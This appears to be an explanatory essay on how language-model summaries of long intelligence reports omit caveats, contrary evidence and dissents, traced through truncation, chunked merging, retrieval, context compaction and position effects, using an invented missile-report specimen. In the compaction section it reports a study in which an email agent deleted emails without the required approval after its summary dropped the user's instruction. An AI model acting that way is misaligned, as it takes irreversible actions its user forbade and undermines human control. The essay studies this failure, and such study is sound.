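# Errors of omission in language-model summaries of long intelligence reports

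## What a long intelligence report contains and what a summary can lose

In a finished intelligence report, analysts tell a decision-maker what they believe about a foreign matter and how well the evidence supports that belief. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can condense such a report into a paragraph within seconds. The paragraph can leave out a warning about the main source, or evidence against the analysts' conclusion, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Such an error of omission is harder to notice than an invented fact, because there is no false sentence for the reader to catch.

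Readers of intelligence can seldom use their own knowledge to fill in what a summary omits. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret events for them, since they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations. Someone who reads only a machine's summary also delegates the reading of the report.

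### Language models in intelligence work

Summarizing was among the first jobs that US agencies gave to language models. By 2024, according to a paper from the Aspen Institute (2024), the CIA's OSIRIS platform was using a language model to synthesize and present large volumes of publicly available material, and the CIA had shared the platform widely with other US agencies. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* describes analysts getting summaries from OSIRIS. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, describes warier managers who had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as document summarization, which SCSP considered well within the models' abilities. Summarization was therefore adopted early partly because it looked safe. That may be right about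 the risk of a model inventing things, but it is much less obvious when the risk is that the model leaves things out.

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the fullest public statement of the agency's plans in a speech on 9 April 2026. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. He said AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and flag trends for analysts to review. Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the coworkers will be in all analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA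 plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays Politico's account, reports that Ellis stressed that people will still make the important decisions.

That first report is hard to assess because none of the three accounts gives its subject, its length, its readers, or the result of any comparison with the underlying evidence. The accounts also differ on how much the machine did. Defense One says AI generated the report, and The Decoder calls it "fully autonomous". Semafor's headline is unqualified, but its closing paragraph says only that the report "may be" the first without human involvement. The plan for coworkers is more informative. Drafting key judgements means choosing the few sentences from a long body of analysis that go on the first page. A model that does this job can leave something out before anyone reads the report.

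US intelligence agencies have been adopting AI faster since April. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered them to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers. The CIA has since reorganized its digital directorate and opened an office to deal with companies. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, plans a mission centre for AI as part of a reorganization that should be fully working in January 2027. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, arguing that there is no risk-free approach to new technology and that the agency has to move fast. None of these announcements includes an error rate for summaries. Most existing measurements come from scientific, medical and humanitarian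 texts, and applying them to intelligence reporting requires an argument in each case.

People inside the profession disagree about this. In the essay *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, warns that analytic products become a synthesis of whatever the AI ranks as the most crucial arguments, and that an analyst short of time may accept the result uncritically. She also expects a pull towards mainstream interpretations at the expense of dissent. This is a plausible account of how omissions would arise and go unnoticed, but Pfaff reports no experiment on it. In *Language Machines*, Barnes (2026), a retired CIA officer and tradecraft instructor, goes further. He would allow models for brainstorming and challenging assumptions but would not trust them with finished intelligence, because nobody can trace how they arrive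 at their output. This objection is weaker for a summary than for a machine's own conclusion, because anyone can compare a summary with the original, but that only helps if someone does.

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* that refusing to use AI carries its own risk, because analysts cannot read everything and patterns that nobody looks for go unseen. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study. The argument can be extended to summaries. If an official would realistically read only the first page of a report, a decent machine summary might show her more of its warnings. The study also calls for standard wording that analysts would use to tell decision-makers about the limits of any AI they had used. This would help with doubts about the tool, but not with doubts that the original analysts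 wrote down and the tool left out.

### How a report states its uncertainty

US analysts write under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The agencies adopted common standards of this kind after the attacks of September 2001 and the flawed assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* recounts this history and criticises the standards as suited to an age of long written reports.

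The current text of Directive 203 dates from 2 January 2015 and replaced a 2007 version. Two later technical amendments concern an ombuds office and annual training, not the likelihood scale. The directive still appears to be in force. It remains on ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, under a notice that all such policies are under review, and an independent list kept by the Federation of American Scientists shows the 2015 date and no successor. ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*, from October 2026, describes new Defense Intelligence Agency guidance that still directs analysts to follow the directive.

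Under the directive a report puts its main message up front. Analysts usually set this out as key judgements, a handful of sentences at the start that state the conclusions. For the probability of an event, they must choose from one of two parallel sets of terms:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
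| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use terms from only one set, and a report that mixes the two needs a disclaimer. The bands are wide, with "likely" covering probabilities from a little better than even to 80 percent. No term on the scale means that an event is certain.

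A judgement states the analysts' confidence as well as the likelihood of an event. Confidence is their view of how well founded the judgement is, given the logic behind it, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. Agencies usually grade it as low, moderate or high. Confidence and likelihood can vary independently. Analysts may have high confidence that the chance of an invasion is roughly even if they have excellent sources close to a leader who has not decided whether to invade. They may also judge an event very likely with low confidence, because their evidence all points one way but there is very little of it.

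ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. This is sensible for a person reading the full page, but a summary made by picking out sentences can keep the likelihood word for word and omit the confidence level in the sentence next to it.

The remaining caveats appear later in the report. Analysts should describe the sources behind their judgements, including each source's access to the information, motives and possible bias, how old the information is, and the chance that an adversary is deceiving the collectors. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a statement summing up the strengths and weaknesses of the source base. If analysts leave it out, the weakness of a crucial source may appear in only one sentence.

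Analysts should also state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills a gap in the evidence, and explain what would happen to the judgement if the assumption proved wrong. They should assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious effects, and name indicators, the observable signs that would change their minds. They should acknowledge significant contrary information. If two agencies' judgements differ significantly, analysts should tell the customer, usually in a footnote or text box.

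A *caveat* is a statement that limits a claim by noting, for example, a weakness of the source, a condition, a gap in collection or a dissent. It can appear fifty pages away from the claim. A *hedge* is a word or phrase inside the claim that lowers its certainty, such as "may", "suggests" or "likely".

It is unclear how far these requirements apply to a machine's summary. The directive covers "each analytic product" and does not mention AI. One of its standards is that the customer should receive the message the analyst meant to send, and the spirit of that standard would seem to extend to summaries. But the check that Ellis described compares drafts with tradecraft standards, so it would not cover a summary that an official requests from an assistant after publication.

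### An invented specimen

The following 60-page report is invented, as are its agencies, source and images. Its one question is whether a state is about to move missiles from its central depot to launch sites near its border. Four of its passages matter most.

- **(A)** On page 1, the key judgement: the state is likely to move the missiles within thirty days. The next sentence gives the analysts' confidence as low.
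- **(B)** On page 4, a caveat: the main source, an officer in the state's military, has only indirect access. He did not see the order for the move and heard of it from a colleague.
- **(C)** On page 31, contrary evidence: satellite images from the week before publication show no loading at the depot and no work at the launch sites.
- **(D)** On page 52, a footnote: one agency dissents. It judges the move unlikely and takes the reported order for part of a yearly exercise.

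The other pages hold what such reports usually hold, among it a history of the missile force, technical data, maps of ranges and roads, the consequences of a move, and a list of indicators. An official asks a language model for a summary in five sentences and receives this, which is also invented:

> The state is likely to move missiles from its central depot to launch sites near the border within the next thirty days. Confidence in this judgement is low. A source in the state's military reports that the general staff has ordered fuel and crews for the move. The missiles could reach two neighbouring capitals from the new sites with a few minutes' warning. Signs that the move has begun would include road closures around the depot and the arrival of guard units at the launch sites.

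The full text supports each of the summary's five sentences, and none of them is false about the missiles. An official who knew Directive 203 would also find much of what she expected, including a likelihood term from the scale and a confidence level in a separate sentence. The summary keeps all of (A) but omits (B), (C) and (D).

### What counts as an omission

An *omission* is something in the source that is absent from the summary and would have changed a careful reader's judgement. The careful reader is a hypothetical person who has the official's question in mind and the patience to read all 60 pages. The summary has an omission if reading the missing passage after the summary would change her estimate of the probability or how far she would rely on that estimate. A good summary of this report would still leave out more than fifty pages, including the history of the missile force, which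 would not change her judgement.

(C) passes the test easily. From the summary, she would think all the evidence pointed towards a move. Recent images of a quiet depot would lower her estimate, or at least make her ask for newer images before anyone acted. (D) also passes. On the directive's scale, the dissenting agency's "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, and the main judgement's "likely" means 55 to 80%. These ranges do not overlap, and she would want to know that professionals with access to the same evidence disagreed so much.

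Leaving out (B) counts as an omission, though a milder and more debatable one than (C), because the summary does keep the low confidence. A careful reader would discount the judgement for that reason, but she could not tell why confidence was low. The cause may be a single second-hand source, good sources that conflict, or a topic that the analysts barely understand, and these call for different questions. The third sentence also suggests that the officer knows of the order at first hand. If she knew (B), she would give his report less weight.

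A weakness of the test is that its result depends on the reader's question. To a transport planner who wants to know which bridges could bear the missile launchers, the road maps matter and the dissent may not, so the same five sentences could be an adequate summary for one reader but not for another. Careful readers also don't always agree about what would have changed their minds. Any list of a report's important contents therefore rests partly on somebody's judgement, which makes omissions hard to count.

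Omission differs from two other faults of summaries. *Fabrication* is content with no basis in the source. *Distortion* is content that does come from the source but has changed its meaning on the way. Applied to the specimen, the differences look like this:

| What happened | Example from the specimen | Would a check of each summary sentence against the report find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "A second source confirms the order." | Yes: the report has no second source |
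| Distortion | "The state will move missiles within thirty days." | Yes: the report has "is likely to" |
| Omission | No mention of the images on page 31 | No: there is no sentence to check |
| Legitimate shortening | No history of the missile force | There is nothing to find |

The model produced the distortion in the table by deleting "likely". This still counts as distortion because the remaining sentence makes a stronger claim than the report does. Removing a hedge changes the claim itself, so comparing the two sentences will reveal the error, whereas removing a caveat leaves the claim exactly as the analysts wrote it. The confidence level is like a caveat in this respect, because a rule keeps it out of the sentence that states the likelihood. If the model had dropped "Confidence in this judgement is low", the first sentence would still have matched the report word for word.

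An omission is also always a fault of the summary, not of the official who never turns to page 31. If she fails to respond to a problem because an automated aid didn't signal it, psychologists who study people monitoring automated systems would call that an "omission error". "Missed-alarm error" is a safer name, because it is harder to confuse with an omission in a summary.

*Faithfulness* is the share of a summary's statements that the source supports, and *coverage* is the share of what matters in the source that the summary contains. The specimen summary scores five out of five on faithfulness. Its coverage depends on which items are listed as important. It contains one of four if only the lettered passages count, and four of seven if the source's report, the range of the missiles and the indicators count too. Researchers have several formulas for coverage, and all of them require such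 a list.

Neither measure can replace the other. A summary that consisted only of the sentence "The state has a central missile depot" would be perfectly faithful but nearly useless. Copying out all 60 pages would score perfectly on both measures without summarizing anything. A developer's report that a model almost never makes unsupported statements is therefore evidence of faithfulness, but a reader can learn very little from it about whether a summary will include the dissent on page 52.

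Length also matters, because a model cannot summarize text it never receives. The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take in at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). At 500 words a page, the specimen is about 30,000 words, which fits easily in the window of a current leading model. A folder of several hundred such reports may not fit. Even when a report fits, the software around the model may pass on only selected passages, which may not include page 31.

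## Evidence lost before the model reads it

The software around a model may cut or condense a report before the model reads it, especially if the model has a small context window. An official who uploads the report may assume that the model reads all of it. *ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026) lists 90 models with context windows from 512 to 10 million tokens, and notes that most self-hosted models still have small limits. An agency that ran such a model on a closed network might have to split up even one report. Three hundred reports like the specimen would total more than 10 million tokens, too many for nearly any model.

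### Truncation

The crudest way to handle a long report is to give the model the text up to a limit and drop the rest. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had language models grade situation reports on disasters, but gave them only the first 20,000 characters of each. Of the 100 professional reports on the three main disasters, 56 were longer than that. When Kumar had a model regrade twelve of the long ones in full, their average completeness score rose by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1.

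The specimen has roughly 3,000 characters to a page, so the same limit would cut it off on page 7. The model would receive (A), the key judgement, and (B), the caveat about the officer's indirect access, but not (C), the satellite images on page 31, or (D), the dissent on page 52. Its summary could still be faithful to the text it received. In another step of the study, Kumar used the first 24,000 and last 6,000 characters of the longest reports. In the specimen, that would keep pages 1 to 8 and 59 to 60, which still leaves out (C) and (D).

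Nautiyal and colleagues point out that models divide text into tokens differently, so software set up for one model can truncate text meant for another without an error message. Developers tend to discover the problem from poor output, and the user may never learn that text was cut.

### Splitting and merging

Software can avoid discarding the end of a file by splitting the file into pieces and having a model summarize each piece, then merge the summaries in batches until one is left. The method became popular for summarizing books. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) used pieces of 8,000 tokens, which would divide the specimen into five pieces of up to fourteen pages. (A) and (B) would fall in the first piece, (C) in the third and (D) in the fourth.

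When the model summarizes the third piece, it has only pages 29 to 42. These include (C), which matters because it conflicts with the key judgement, but the key judgement is in another piece. By itself, (C) reports that nothing happened, so a model with limited space could reasonably keep the technical data around it instead. The merging step has the key judgement, but the summary of the third piece may already have left out the images.

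(B) is safer at this size because it is only three pages from the claim it limits, so the model receives both together. Two-page pieces would separate them and leave (B) as exposed as (C). The model would then read that an officer heard of an order from a colleague, but not that the report's main judgement depends on him. *ToM* (2025) identifies such broken links as the major challenge for methods that process pieces independently. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale, where a single fact is split between two pieces.

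The instructions for summarizing each piece also matter. The system in *sui-1* (2026) prompts the model for 300 to 600 words per piece, whatever the piece's size. Its merging prompt instructs the model to remove repetition but preserve all unique information. That should help preserve a caveat that appears only once, provided a partial summary included it.

Splitting a report can also improve its summary. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by missed links between pieces, by the length of the input, and by faulty merging. If errors grow fast enough with length and few links cross the pieces, a weaker model that reads the pieces separately can outperform a stronger one that reads the whole input at once. The method might work well for an inventory of missile bases, but it does not suit a judgement that is contradicted by evidence thirty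 pages away.

Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, compared the main methods on collections of roughly a hundred documents. An automatic score estimated how much of a reference summary's content each machine summary contained, which is a form of coverage. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Method | Synthetic news and conversations | Background to news events | Current events |
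|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 31.8% | 18.1% | 39.1% |
| Retrieval of selected documents | 36.3% | 20.0% | 37.9% |
| Splitting and merging | 14.5% | 15.5% | 33.8% |
| Running summary | 22.6% | 11.8% | 31.7% |

Merging did worse than using the whole input on all three sets, though the gap was small on the two news sets. With another model, Jamba-1.5-Mini, merging did slightly better on those two. The first author rated the summaries of 62 synthetic collections without knowing which system wrote each one, and marked the merged summary as worst 44 times.

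Pratapa and Mitamura also scored the intermediate summaries, and the best of these contained more of the important content than the final ones. They also often scored higher than summaries made from the whole input. The comparison somewhat favors the intermediate stage because it uses the best of many outputs, but it suggests that the models found much of the material and then lost it in merging. Higher-level summaries were more abstract and often left out names and numbers. Splitting the input into larger pieces, up to 32,000 tokens, barely helped. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may merge better. Collections of news articles also repeat their main facts many times, whereas an intelligence report may mention contrary evidence only once.

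One remedy is to carry original passages along with the summaries. Ou and Lapata tried this on court files and novels of more than 100,000 tokens. The version that most often scored best gave the model both the partial summaries and sentences extracted from the source. Most of their measures assess faithfulness, so the benefit for coverage is less certain. Their software also makes its first selection of sentences from each piece separately, so it would have to select the paragraph on page 31 without reference to page 1.

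A running summary partly solves this problem. The model reads the summary so far with the next piece, then updates the summary. When it reaches page 31, it already has the key judgement and could recognize the conflict. But it must then keep (C) through every later update, and (B) through even more because it came earlier. Pratapa and Mitamura found that running summaries often included important content and then dropped it as less important documents followed. Their runs made one update per document, sometimes a hundred or more, while the specimen has only five pieces, so the loss for one report should be smaller.

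### Retrieval

Retrieval gives the model only the parts of a file that best match a request. The software cuts the file into passages and converts each one, and the request, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the model the passages whose embeddings are closest to the request's. These passages keep their original wording, so "likely" stays "likely". *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that it helped to keep the original text when storing long conversations, because even a language model's summaries lost specific details.

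A passage can be important without resembling the request. Suppose the official asks whether the state will move missiles to the border. The key judgement uses nearly the same words, but (C) is about images, a depot and loading, and (B) is about what an officer heard from a colleague. (B) and (C) could both rank below a page on the history of earlier missile moves.

A request for a general summary gives retrieval software even less to match. When a dataset had no question, Pratapa and Mitamura used "Generate a summary of the document" as the query. Retrieval still did well in their tests, but they passed up to 32,000 tokens to the model, which would be nearly the whole specimen report. A system that passed on ten 100-word passages would give the model two pages out of sixty.

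Some software instead has the model answer the question from each piece separately, then picks one of the answers. Nautiyal and colleagues tested ways of picking the answer, using collections of factual questions. No method that ranked answers by content reliably beat taking the answer from the first piece that produced one, so they made this the default. This rule is reasonable for a fact that appears in one place. In the specimen, however, the answer from the first piece would be that a move is likely, and the software would never use an answer from the piece with the images.

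*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test to intelligence work. Its system gathers news articles about an event, generates strategic questions, finds claims that bear on them, and writes summaries with links to the sources. An expert analyst who edited the drafts to an acceptable standard removed less than 2.5% of the generated text and spent most of the effort adding evidence. This is consistent with a system that fabricates little and omits more, but one editor is weak evidence, the models are old, and the analyst may have drawn the additions from outside the articles the system retrieved.

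### An assistant's compression of its own context

An assistant can also lose evidence that it has already read. Suppose an analyst has an assistant read the specimen and then a dozen other files. When the conversation nears the limit of the window, the software has a model summarize everything so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary leaves out does not reach the model in later steps. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the next compaction also starts from that summary, which is the assistant's only record of the text it replaced.

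If the summary reduces the specimen to "move likely, confidence low", the assistant will answer the analyst's later questions from that line unless it reopens the file. Nothing in the line would prompt it to look for satellite images. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can detect such errors from the compacted text alone.

The available measurements concern users' instructions, not caveats in reports. An instruction such as "don't act until I tell you to" resembles a caveat in that it limits a task without being its goal, so a summary that omits it still seems complete. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this instruction to an agent that was suggesting emails for deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the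 summary had omitted the instruction.

In a wider test, Wang and colleagues found that compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of such instructions. This figure may be too low for ordinary use, because the test inserted instructions into long conversations, many of which were assembled from separate ones. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of 269 instructions. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If summaries drop a report's caveats at rates similar to the last two, an average over all the report's contents will understate how often caveats are lost.

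Wang and colleagues largely solved the problem by keeping the instructions in a separate list. A small model extracted the instructions from the user's messages, the software attached the list to each summary, and retention rose above 90%. A list of caveats could accompany an intelligence report in the same way, but it would be harder to compile because nothing in a paragraph about a quiet depot marks it as a caveat to page 1.

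### The arithmetic of repeated condensation

If each stage of condensing keeps an item with probability *p*, and losses at different stages are independent, the item survives *k* stages with probability *p*ᵏ. An item with a 90% chance of surviving each stage has a 73% chance of surviving three stages (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a 35% chance of surviving ten.

The number of stages grows slowly with the size of the file. The specimen needs two, one to summarize its five pieces and one to merge the summaries. The folder of three hundred reports makes about 1,300 pieces. If each partial summary has 500 words, about thirteen fit into a merging step of 8,000 tokens, so the 1,300 summaries become about a hundred, then eight, then one. Those three merges and the first round of summaries make four stages. If a detail has a 0.9 chance of surviving each stage, it has a 0.66 chance of surviving all four.

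Compactions probably do not lose information independently, however. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules against cheating through repeated compactions of a programming task. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 rules, so it kept 69%. If every compaction independently kept 69% of what was left, under 3% would remain after ten. But the tenth summary was missing an average of 1.93 rules, which leaves 36%. These averages pool different models and runs of different lengths, so they do not trace one set of rules throughout, but the gap is large enough to count as evidence against independence.

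A likely explanation is that some items are much easier to lose than others. Suppose four-fifths of a report's items are safe at every stage and the remaining fifth have a 50% chance of surviving each one. On average, 90% of items survive the first stage. After three stages 82.5% of all items survive, more than the 73% that independence predicts, but only 12.5% of the vulnerable ones do. If caveats are mostly in the vulnerable fifth, the average overstates how many of them survive. Losses also differ by model. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped on average 0.51 of the three rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

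Losing one sentence can also make another more likely to be lost. Once a summary has lost the sentence about low confidence, (B) no longer explains anything in it and becomes easier to drop. Repetition makes a claim more likely to survive. If the main claim appears in four pieces and each partial summary has a 50% chance of keeping it, there is a 94% chance that at least one will, while a caveat that appears in only one piece has a 50% chance. The last stage usually cuts the most, since it must reduce hundreds or thousands of words to perhaps five sentences. Repeated paraphrase may also make the surviving claims sound more certain.

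### Reports that look complete

Evidence can be missing because nobody gave it to the model. Kumar compared 121 professional situation reports on five disasters (a cyclone, two hurricanes, an earthquake and a flood) with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from English-language tweets. Humanitarian agencies use situation reports to coordinate relief, and the professional ones list figures, needs and actions under a date and the name of the issuing organization.

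To score the reports, Kumar derived a schema of 15 slots, such as casualties, access constraints and funding, from professional reports on Cyclone Idai. A language model acting as judge gave each slot 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if present, and a report's completeness score was the average. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.827 on Idai and the professionals scored 0.821. This difference of 0.006 is well within chance, and the professionals scored higher with three other judges. The long professional reports gained 0.056, roughly ten times that difference, when the judge received them in full.

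The schema has no slot for hedging. The model that first labelled the contents of the professional reports had instructions to note hedged figures, but it labelled them inconsistently. Those labels therefore fell into several small groups, and Kumar reviewed only the 25 largest of the 382 groups. As a result, a draft could change "an unconfirmed 200 deaths" to "200 deaths" and still get full marks for casualties.

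Standard automatic metrics did not track completeness. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference report, did not correlate significantly with completeness on any of the three main disasters. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, correlated negatively with completeness on all three (−0.43 to −0.47), partly because it gave longer reports lower scores. When a language model simply rated quality, its ratings had a weak positive correlation with completeness on one disaster and negative correlations on the other two. A buyer who chose a reporting tool by BERTScore might therefore get less complete reports.

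The machine reports did much worse on figures than on slots. On the three main disasters, they reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0% of the official figures from the same day, mainly because most of those figures were missing from the input tweets. Exact matching found only 14.3 to 19.6% of the official figures anywhere in the day's tweets, and only four of the 25 matches Kumar checked by hand were genuine. Of the figures in the machine reports, 85 to 90% matched the tweets, and nearly all of the matches checked by hand were genuine. The models were therefore mostly faithful to their input, and a stronger model could not have recovered figures missing from the tweets.

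The same problem arises whenever software passes only part of an intelligence report to the model. If the model receives seven pages of the specimen, a reader who checks its summary against those pages may find nothing missing. But the official asked about all 60 pages, so for her leaving out the images is still an omission, and a reader can find it only by checking the summary against the original file.

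## Evidence in the middle of a long input

Even when the model receives all 60 pages of the specimen, it may use (C), the satellite images on page 31, less than a passage on page 1. The cause could be the content of (C) or its place in the report. If a model uses information better or worse only because of where it appears in the input, the difference is called a *position effect*.

To measure it, researchers move one fact through an input and keep everything else the same. They usually take a question and a document that contains the answer, surround that document with others, and then ask the question several times with the document in a different place each time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, express the result as a single gap:

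Δ = score at the best position − score at the worst position

If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly when the answer comes first, 74% when it is in the middle and 78% when it comes last, its gap is 6 points, the highest score minus the lowest. Even a model unaffected by position would seldom have a gap of exactly zero, because its scores would still vary by chance.

### One answer among twenty documents

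Nelson Liu and colleagues made the effect widely known in 2023 under the name "lost in the middle". The models they tested answered best when the document containing the answer was at the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document moved to the middle. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reuses the published test data and reports that accuracy hardly changed as the number of documents rose from 10 to 30 with the answer fixed in first place. For the one model in that comparison, position mattered more than the amount of text, at least up to 30 documents.

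Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on much newer models. They put the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th of 20 documents and asked 500 questions in each of four languages, with the question always after the documents. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points, for models answering without extended reasoning:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
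| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The number after each Qwen3 model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. The smallest model has the largest gap in every language, and the larger ones mostly have gaps of no more than 5 points in languages other than Arabic. GPT-5.2's English gap of 2.1 points is ten or eleven questions out of 500, which could well be chance. The effect has shrunk, but most models still had a faint U-shape.

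This is good news for an official who asks a specific question. If she asked a large model whether satellite images showed any loading at the depot, it would probably matter little that the answer was on page 31. But to ask this, she would have to suspect that the report discussed such images. The test was also fairly easy, because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random and few of them would have looked like a plausible source for the answer, whereas most of an intelligence report is about the same subject as the passage that matters.

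### A task buried among similar tasks

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report far larger effects in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They compared how often nine models from five Chinese developers solved a school mathematics problem when it was at the end of a long filler text and when it was in the middle. The inputs were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long. The filler was similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news.

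The table's two 64,000-token columns are for filler with worked solutions, and its three 8,000-token columns are for unanswered problems. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | 64,000: end | 64,000: middle | 8,000: end | 8,000: middle | 8,000: middle, with a copy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 | 100 |
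| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 90 | 64 | 92 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 80 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 40 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 | 98 |

The ninth model, the small Qwen 2.5-7B, solved 94% of the problems at the end of the longest input and none in the middle. Worked solutions hardly affected most of the newer models, but unanswered problems hurt every model in the table.

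Unrelated prose did much less harm. Zhang and colleagues tried it on five of the models, and at 8,000 tokens each model scored within 4 points as well with the problem in the middle as with it at the end. Three of them stayed within that range at every length, while Qwen fell by 30 points at 64,000 tokens. Similar filler is worse partly because the models often solved a filler problem instead of the intended one. Across the five models, 76% of the errors in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% of the errors at the end.

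The last column of the table shows a check on whether the models could do the task. When Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle of an 8,000-token input and added a copy at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal score. Adding the copy in the middle instead was less reliable, raising Kimi k2.5 from 40 to 92% but leaving Qwen at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, a copy at the end fully restored the scores of two of the four models they checked, while the other two remained 10 and 12 points short. They present the extra copy as a diagnostic test rather than a fix, because it makes the task more recent, more frequent and more conspicuous all at once.

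These results should be discounted somewhat. Each condition had only 50 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Zhang and colleagues also concede that, where the filler consists of unanswered questions, the "positional sensitivity" they report may only reflect confusion among questions. Little in such an input would lead a model to answer the problem in the middle rather than one of the dozens of others.

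### Reconciling the two results

The most important difference is that Li and colleagues moved the evidence and kept the question at the end, next to where the model starts its answer, while Zhang and colleagues moved the question. An official normally puts her request before or after the report, so Li and colleagues' test is more realistic for her purposes. Zhang and colleagues' result is more relevant to an instruction buried in a long conversation.

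The surrounding text also differed. It is easier to confuse the target with another problem of the same kind than with a random document. (C) is open to the same confusion, because the same chapter might describe older images of the same depot, or images of other depots where loading did take place. A model could attach the wrong date or site to an observation even if it were generally no worse at using the middle of an input. The results for similar filler are therefore relevant to (C), even though the task was different.

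Some models do worse as the input gets longer. With worked solutions as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost nothing at any length. The specimen has roughly 40,000 tokens, which is between the two longer inputs. Li and colleagues used 20 documents throughout, so the small gaps they found may not hold for a folder of reports.

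Newer and larger models usually do better, with exceptions. MiMo-V2.5-Pro had a smaller drop than its predecessor on mathematics at 8,000 tokens but a larger one on science questions, 22 points compared with 6. Results are also mixed for extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working at length before it answers. Li and colleagues call models that use it "nearly immune" to position effects, but DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode lost 14 points among 8,000 tokens of unanswered problems and 22 at the longest length, although a second run at that length differed by 14 points. Of the four newest models Zhang and colleagues tested, three used extended reasoning, and their drops were not clearly different from that of the fourth.

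*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which some models favored the beginning of an input and others the end, and the balance shifted with length and task. A single figure for how much language models lose in the middle is therefore misleading, and an agency would have to measure its own model on documents like its own.

### Where the U-shape comes from

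Most large language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called its state and passes the states through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* updates every state with a weighted average of other tokens' states. The model then predicts the next token from the state of the last token, so information on page 31 can affect the prediction only if some of it reaches that state.

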